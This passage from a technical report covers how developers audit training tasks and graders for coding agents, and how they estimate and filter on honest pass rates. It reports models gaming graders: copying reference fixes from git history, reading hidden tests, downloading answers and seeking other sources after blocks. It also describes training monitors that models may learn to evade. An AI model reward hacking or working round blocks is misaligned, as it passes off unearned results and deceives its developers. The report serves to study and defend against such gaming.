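Most of the other rejected tasks had tests for something unrelated or a reference fix that didn't fully solve the issue. Scale-SWE has the largest share of loose tests, even though its makers had a model write each issue from the tests. That method keeps the tests from requiring more than the issue says, but patches that do less than the issue says can still pass.

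#### Comparing patches with the reference

A patch that an attacker calls wrong may be correct. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches without showing it the reference fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed matched the fix except for trivial differences. When Rajan showed the model an excerpt of the fix and told it to avoid that fix, only 6 of 141 matched.

To catch less obvious cases, a model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference fix, dropped any input whose result varied, and then ran it on each patch. A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, since the difference may concern something the issue doesn't specify. Sonnet 5.5's hackable share of 57.8% counts any difference in behaviour. The difference appeared on an input that the issue describes in only 21.8% of the tasks.

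The 57.8% is an average of three runs on all 49 tasks. The runs found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, and 35 tasks were hackable in at least one run, so a single run misses some weak graders even with a strong attacker. The three attacks and the comparison scripts cost $14.36 in model use, or about 29 cents per task, plus a few hours of computing.

#### Terminal and science tasks

Rajan also describes an audit of 1,968 terminal tasks that used hacker, fixer and solver agents. It found 323 hackable tasks, or 16%. A model judge confirmed the hacks, and people checked 49 of the tasks by hand. The hacks became a public dataset, Terminal Wrench, and range from faking a program's output to altering standard libraries. Bercovich, who worked on the dataset, recommends running every proposed task with a prompt that asks the model to hack it.

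Some weak graders are easier to find by corrupting a correct output than by having an agent attack the task. For 40 science tasks, Rajan corrupted the reference solution's output in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or replacing them with invalid values, and ran 780 corrupted versions through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong output, including one that checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. An agent that spent up to an hour attacking each task finished four of those five tasks and passed none. The agent was looking for shortcuts, whereas the corrupted outputs exposed loose tolerances and values that the graders never read.

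#### Effect on training

Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on the 7,500 accepted tasks and another on 7,500 tasks, nearly all rejected, with the same mix of collections. The copy trained on accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points of comparison. Most of the paper's comparisons use one training run per condition. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of filtering an ordinary pool, in which 42% of the tasks would already be acceptable. Since the rejected tasks included both loose and strict tests, the result doesn't show which fault did more harm.

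### A blind human solve

A task can look sound after these checks even though no model has ever passed it. A passing reference solution is weak evidence that the task is feasible, because the solution's author knew the answer. Bercovich warns about reference solutions that apply the fix without first taking any step that could have revealed the problem. This suggests that the solutions rely on knowledge the prompt doesn't give.

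In a blind solve, a person attempts the task with only what the model gets. If the real grader accepts an honest solution, the task can be solved with that information. If the solution is correct but fails, the tests are too strict. If the person can't solve the task, it may still be sound but too hard for that person. The check provides almost no evidence about whether the tests are too loose, because the solver isn't looking for shortcuts. It can also make a task with an incomplete prompt look solvable if the solver knows the project and fills the gap from memory.

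A blind solve requires as many hours of skilled work as the task takes. Even the revision of SWE-bench Pro took 404 engineer-hours for 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes each. It therefore makes sense to save blind solves for tasks that have no passes and have not been ruled out by quicker checks.

Reading failed attempts can first narrow the list of tasks to check. Bercovich runs a model on a task five times and looks for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening a text editor that it couldn't operate. That is a limitation of the model, so the task could stay.

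### Repair instead of removal

Removing every faulty task can be wasteful. Liu and colleagues would have lost 30% of their pool by removing only the tasks with loose tests. A developer can instead fix the prompt or the tests, whichever is at fault.

When the tests check reasonable behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention, the developer can add it to the prompt. One issue for cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, is a request to keep existing files when a user's script fails. Two of the three key tests also require this when a template contains an undefined variable, so the rewritten issue covers both cases. Liu and colleagues rewrote 1,233 issues this way, but rejected tasks whose tests required a particular implementation.

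A rewritten prompt can also reveal too much about the solution. No second model reviewed these rewrites. Badertdinov and colleagues measured the problem in 509 prompts that a model wrote from descriptions of finished code changes. According to a model judge, 23% revealed implementation details, but only 2.4% gave away the solution.

#### Strengthening loose tests

For the 5,351 tasks with loose tests, Liu and colleagues had a model write stricter ones. Each new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established behaviour, so that the new tests wouldn't be too strict. They also had to accept the reference fix and reject the old code. This worked for 4,909 tasks, or 92%.

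They then trained one copy of the model with the original tests and another with the stricter ones, on the same 4,889 tasks. The copy with stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other scored no higher than 55.5% in 350 steps. In other runs, they treated differences of less than about two points as noise. This gap is larger, but it probably comes from a single run with each set of tests.

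The stricter tests also changed which tasks stayed in training. The system retired a task once all eight attempts passed. With the original tests, it had retired 41% of the tasks by step 250, compared with 29% with the stricter tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to false passes, although the two copies had also learned different things by then. If false passes are the cause, loose tests make a filter's upper limit discard tasks that the model hasn't mastered.

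New tests that reject the old code may still accept the wrong patches that used to pass. Liu and colleagues later added a step that requires the tests to reject those patches, but they ran it on only 20 tasks.

#### Why repairs need execution

Rajan tested repairs more closely on eight hackable tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three that the first audit had wrongly flagged. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests meant to block the known exploits. The reference fix failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on it. Some of these tests imported code from the wrong place, and at least one asserted the opposite of what the documentation says. Adding such a test to a grader would turn a hackable task into one that even the reference fix can't pass.

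A model judge then decided whether each test blocked the exploit it was written for. Across four runs, the judge marked 92 tests as blocking their exploits, and execution could determine whether the judge was right in 61 of those cases.

| What execution showed | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The test accepts the reference fix and rejects the exploit | 31 |
| The test rejects the reference fix | 14 |
| The test accepts both | 16 |

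The judge was therefore wrong in 30 of 61 cases. Running each test on the reference fix first eliminates 14 of these errors but not the other 16. In the run without that step, the judge reported that seven of the eight hackable tasks were repaired, and execution confirmed one. In the main run, which included the step, the judge reported five and execution confirmed two. But because files were mixed up, most of the tests in the main run targeted the wrong exploits, so the two runs don't show how much the step helps.

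Eight tasks are too few to say how often repairs fail in general, but repair can work when new tests are run to decide which ones to keep. In a later experiment, Rajan kept a new test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This produced a test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes found in SWE-smith's training data, or 90%.

Each of those tests blocks one known mistake. Other wrong patches may still pass, so a repaired task needs to be searched again for them. The hacker-fixer method repeatedly alternates between attack and repair. In one project that Rajan cites, this reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking Terminal-Bench graders from 69.9% to 12.1%.

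## Checking passes and repeating the checks during training

Before training, a developer can check for ways a grader could go wrong. Once a model has attempted the tasks, the developer can also inspect the attempts the grader accepted and count how many are correct. This gives an estimate of the honest pass rate s, which can be used for filtering instead of p.

### Filtering on the honest pass rate

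The procedure for each task has five steps:

1. Have the reference model make n attempts.
2. Run the grader on every attempt and count the passes, k. The measured pass rate is k/n.
3. Examine the passes with a stronger check, for example by reading the full record of each attempt and running its patch on new inputs.
4. Count the passes that the check approves, c. Estimate s as c/n and g as (k − c)/n.
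5. Keep the task if the estimate of s lies within the filter's limits and the check found no false passes. If it found any, repair the task and return to step 1, or drop the task if no repair works.

Suppose three tasks each have four passes in 16 attempts, so p is 0.25 for all of them.

| Task | Correct passes | False passes | Estimate of s | Estimate of g | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
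| A | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Keep |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.19 | Repair the grader |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | Repair or drop |

A filter on p would treat all three tasks alike. Task B is solvable, but if the developer trained on it unchanged, three of every four rewarded attempts would be wrong. Task C may be exploit-only, or it may be a hard task with a weak grader. Even if its honest pass rate were 0.05, 16 attempts would contain no correct pass 44% of the time. The developer could find out which it is by fixing the grader and having a person attempt the task.

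The developer should also inspect passes before applying the upper limit, because false passes can make a task look too easy.

Repairing every task with a false pass can take a lot of work, and dropping them all can remove much of the data. In the SWE-Gym audit, more than half of the tasks with a passing patch had at least one false pass. A developer can instead keep these tasks and use the stronger check to decide the reward during training, so that the reward follows s.

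Inspecting passes doesn't help with tasks the model never passes, including those whose tests reject all correct work. It also can't reveal a weakness the model hasn't exploited yet.

### When the stronger check makes mistakes

Let a be the share of correct passes that the check approves, and b the share of false passes that it approves. On average, the procedure then gives

estimate of s = a × s + b × g

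If a is 0.9, b is 0.2 and the values in the table are the true rates, the estimates average 0.225 for task A, 0.09 for task B and 0.05 for task C. The check makes the clean task look harder than it is and the other two look more solvable than they are.

The error on task C matters most, because one approved pass may be enough to keep a task. This check catches 80% of false passes, but there is still a 56% chance that it approves at least one false pass in 16 attempts at task C. Requiring two approved passes lowers that chance to 19% and still keeps task A 90% of the time. These figures assume that the check's mistakes are independent. But a check that misses an exploit once will probably miss it again, so requiring a second approval may add little.

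A developer who knows a and b can correct the average for a whole pool. If the check approves a share v of the passes, then

share of passes that are correct = (v − b) / (a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, with a and b measured on human-labelled cases. With the values above, an approval rate of 83% means that 90% of the passes are correct, while a rate of 48% means that only 40% are.

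The correction is less useful when the check is weak. An error of one percentage point in v becomes an error of 1.4 points in the result when a − b is 0.7, but 10 points when a − b is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. The formula also fails on single tasks, where it gives −29% if the check approves none of four passes.

A check may find no failures only because it can't recognise them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out transactions, argues that such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate unless the developer also has independent human labels. The paper estimates that its judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns.

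Stricter tests can reject correct solutions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the *SWE-ABS* team inspected all 500 tasks whose tests it had strengthened and found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference patch. The team revised or removed those tests before its main evaluation. A few such mistakes can change a result considerably. When Rajan removed the three wrongly flagged tasks from the first audit's 14, the gap in pass rates between flagged and unflagged tasks fell from 14.1 to 7.6 percentage points.

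### How many passes to inspect

If a share r of the passes in a pool is false, a random sample of m passes contains no false ones with probability

(1 − r)^m

In SWE-Gym, r was about 0.26, so a sample of ten passes would include no false ones about 5% of the time. Detecting rarer false passes requires larger samples.

| Share of passes that are false | Inspections needed for at most a 5% chance of missing them all |
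| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 26% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The figures in the table apply only if the reviewer recognises every false pass. At r = 0.26, a reviewer who recognises only a fifth of them would need 57 inspections instead of ten.

A random sample shows how common false passes are in the pool, but not which tasks produce them. For a task with only one or two passes, someone has to read every pass, because those passes are the only evidence that the task has an honest solution. If one of two passes is false, a reviewer who reads only one has a 50% chance of missing it.

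A reviewer who only wants to know whether a task is feasible can stop at the first correct pass. In the earlier pool of 1,000 invented tasks, the filter kept 514 tasks with about 2,000 passes in total. Stopping early would reduce the reading to about 660 passes: one for each of the 420 sound tasks and all 240 on the exploit-only tasks. But stopping early can miss weak graders on solvable tasks, which the reviewer would find only by reading more passes.

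### Unearned passes in benchmark results

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI inspected 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the grader accepted the attempt but it didn't solve the intended task. The integrity gap is their term for the share of passes that are unearned.

An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the record shows a specific exploit or misrepresentation linked to the grade, and evidence that the model chose it knowingly. In one violation, GPT-5.6 Sol found the real fix for an Ansible task in the project's git history, read it and submitted nearly identical code. In an unearned pass that wasn't a violation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one.

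For each pass, a program first scans the record for warning signs, such as commands that read the git history. A language model then accepts or rejects the pass, and a second model challenges that decision. The challenger looks for a violation if the first model accepted the pass, and tests the evidence if the first model rejected it. When the two disagree, a third model decides. Disagreements changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

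Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts independently. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases (87%), but their chance-corrected score of 0.25 implies that they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. The automated method matched them on all 31 cases where they agreed on the exact label. These were probably the clearer cases, though, and a method with an error rate as high as 9% could still produce 31 matches in a row.

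Violation rates were highest on SWE-Bench Pro V1.0. The researchers compared each developer's models only on tasks that all of them had passed, except that the newest model in each group passed fewer of those tasks.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval | Integrity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15–38% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60–84% | 73% |
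| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4–25% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1–7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59–76% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–4% | 4% |

On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate was above 13%. A filter should use the integrity gap and not the violation rate alone. For example, few of GPT-5.1 Codex's unearned passes met the standard for a violation, but all of them would have earned reward in training.

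Luo and colleagues caution that the models did not all have the same access to git history and the internet, which may explain part of the changes between models. Opus 4.7 also had three attempts per task, while the others had one. A task counted if any attempt contained a violation, so the extra attempts tend to raise the rate for Opus 4.7, and the increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than it looks.

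The results for the two Fable models show how misleading p can be. Each model attempted the same 70 tasks once. Fable 5 passed 52, but 39 of those passes were violations, leaving 13 honest passes. Fable 5.1 passed 36 with four violations, leaving 32. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the pass rate fell from 74% to 51%, while the honest pass rate, based on the audit's verdicts, rose from 19% to 46%.

#### Closing the route and the channel

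After finding an exploit, the researchers block it with the smallest change they can, replay the recorded exploit, and confirm that the reference solution still passes. Then they run new attempts and audit those too, because a model may reach the same information another way.

On one SWE-Bench Pro task, a repair removed the real fix from the git history, and the recorded exploit no longer worked. But the task's files still contained a readable copy of the hidden test, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the researchers removed the copy, no new attempt reached the protected information, and one passed legitimately. However, a few clean attempts are limited evidence. If one in seven attempts finds a route, there is still about a 29% chance that eight attempts will all miss it.

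Another task, from *Agents' Last Exam*, asks for a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had downloaded the description from different places online, so the researchers blocked network access instead of individual addresses. Each model then made three new attempts, and the only pass was one by Fable 5. After a repair like this, the developer has to measure the pass rate again.

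### Why one audit isn't enough

The company Poolside needed several rounds of inspection to find the exploits its model was using. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run for the company's Laguna M.1 model. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, so the team suspected an exploit and began reading the model's attempts.

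The model had been copying fixes from the projects' git history. The team removed the later history, but on further reading found the model trying to get the project from GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the model tried package registries, web archives and another code-hosting site. Some of these attempts failed, but a model that keeps trying other sources may eventually find one that works.

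Some cases were hard to judge. On a graphics task, the model found a well-known program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration. Software engineers do this too, and Adams and colleagues didn't consider it outright cheating. Telling the model not to copy solutions reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. The team is also building model judges for the exploits it has found. Because those judges catch only known exploits, people and models still review samples of attempts.

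An audit also goes out of date because training changes the model's behaviour. An exploit that was too rare to appear in the first audit can become common once training rewards it. Prime Intellect's planted exploit spread within about 20 steps, so a developer who checked every 50 steps could miss the whole rise. The values of a and b go out of date too, since a check that detects the old exploits may miss new ones.

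*The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that the Qwen team updated throughout training. The monitor compared the record of each attempt with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix, and the system penalised attempts that matched. After each training interval, an automated reviewer read recent attempts, prioritising those that triggered the monitor and those that passed. The team added new shortcuts that recurred to the list before training continued.

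Averaged across three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed 69% of tasks and the one trained with it passed 61%. Excluding the passes that the monitor flagged, the figures were 40% and 61%. The same kind of monitor supplied both the training penalty and the final measurement, so the second model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect, and the true improvement may be smaller.

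Using a check to assign reward creates this risk more directly than using it to choose tasks. If the check misses a fifth of the false passes on an exploit-only task, only those missed passes are rewarded, and training makes similar attempts more likely. This is a reason to keep a separate check, or human reviewers, whose results are not used to assign reward.

### How the Beam team revised its tasks

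Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes repeated checks in a much larger training run. The company filtered several million tasks down to nearly one million for the reinforcement learning of Beam, its first open-weight model. After each round of experiments, the team read attempts to see whether faulty tasks explained the successes or failures. When it saw a new exploit, it removed the affected tasks, and the pool shrank over time.

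During training on software and terminal tasks, a judge examined every attempt that passed. If it found an exploit, the attempt received the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. The team updated the judge's instructions as new exploits appeared. With a perfect judge, every attempt in a group on an exploit-only task would get the same correctness score, so the task would affect the model only through the separate length penalty.

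The judge saw only the final patch. A patch copied from the git history can look exactly like one the model wrote itself, so this judge could miss the most common violation that Luo and colleagues found. Reflection tried to prevent such copying by removing later history from the task files. It also monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of exploitation. It didn't base rewards on this monitoring, so it didn't directly train the model to hide those signs.

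The team wanted tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy, and it distinguished real difficulty from faults that mimic it. An impossible question, a website the model can't open or a badly formatted prompt can push the pass rate towards zero. A leaked answer can make a hard task look easy. In competitive programming, some time limits suited C++ but were impossible to meet in Python, so the team used those problems only with C++.

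When every attempt in a group failed on a software task, model judges investigated whether the task was hard, the prompt incomplete, the environment broken or the grader wrong. For science questions adapted from online forums, the team compared several attempts with the reference answer. If the attempts agreed with one another but not with the reference, the reference was probably wrong. If a rejected answer was defensible under another reading, the question was ambiguous. If equivalent answers received different grades, the grader was inconsistent.

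For professional office work, Reflection removed tasks with credible shortcuts until it had repaired and retested them. For terminal work, it discarded any task that a strong model failed in every one of a set number of attempts. Reflection acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is impossible, so this rule probably removed some sound tasks too.

### Sudden rises in the pass rate

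A sudden rise in the pass rate, like the one Poolside saw, is a good reason to read passes. If the jump was 20 percentage points and came entirely from an exploit, about 31% of the passes afterwards were false, and reading ten at random would turn up at least one false pass about 98% of the time. Comparing scores across benchmarks also helps, since an exploit that depends on one benchmark's files won't raise scores on the others.

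But a model can also improve quickly without exploiting its tasks. Beam reliably solved about 10% of its competitive-programming tasks at the start of training and about 70% at the end, which Reflection presents as ordinary progress. Reflection also found that it could predict how a behaviour would spread by looking at how common it was before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. Both good and bad behaviour can spread this way, so a steep curve alone doesn't distinguish them.

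A change to the task can have the same effect. After Zhang and colleagues repaired the moto prompt, the base model passed almost every time without any training. Longer time limits, better tools or a fixed server could also raise many pass rates at once, so a developer should check what changed before attributing the increase to the model.

Chance alone causes many apparent jumps in the pass rates of individual tasks. If 1,000 tasks each have a steady pass rate of 25%, about 27 will have five or more passes in the next eight attempts. A developer can run more attempts on those tasks before reviewing them, or look for exploits that appear on several tasks at once.

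A model may also be exploiting tasks when its pass rate is steady. In the Qwen run without a monitor, the total pass rate could keep rising while the pass rate excluding flagged passes fell sharply late in training. A developer who waited for a sudden jump might never have inspected the flagged passes, so developers need to read some passes on a fixed schedule.
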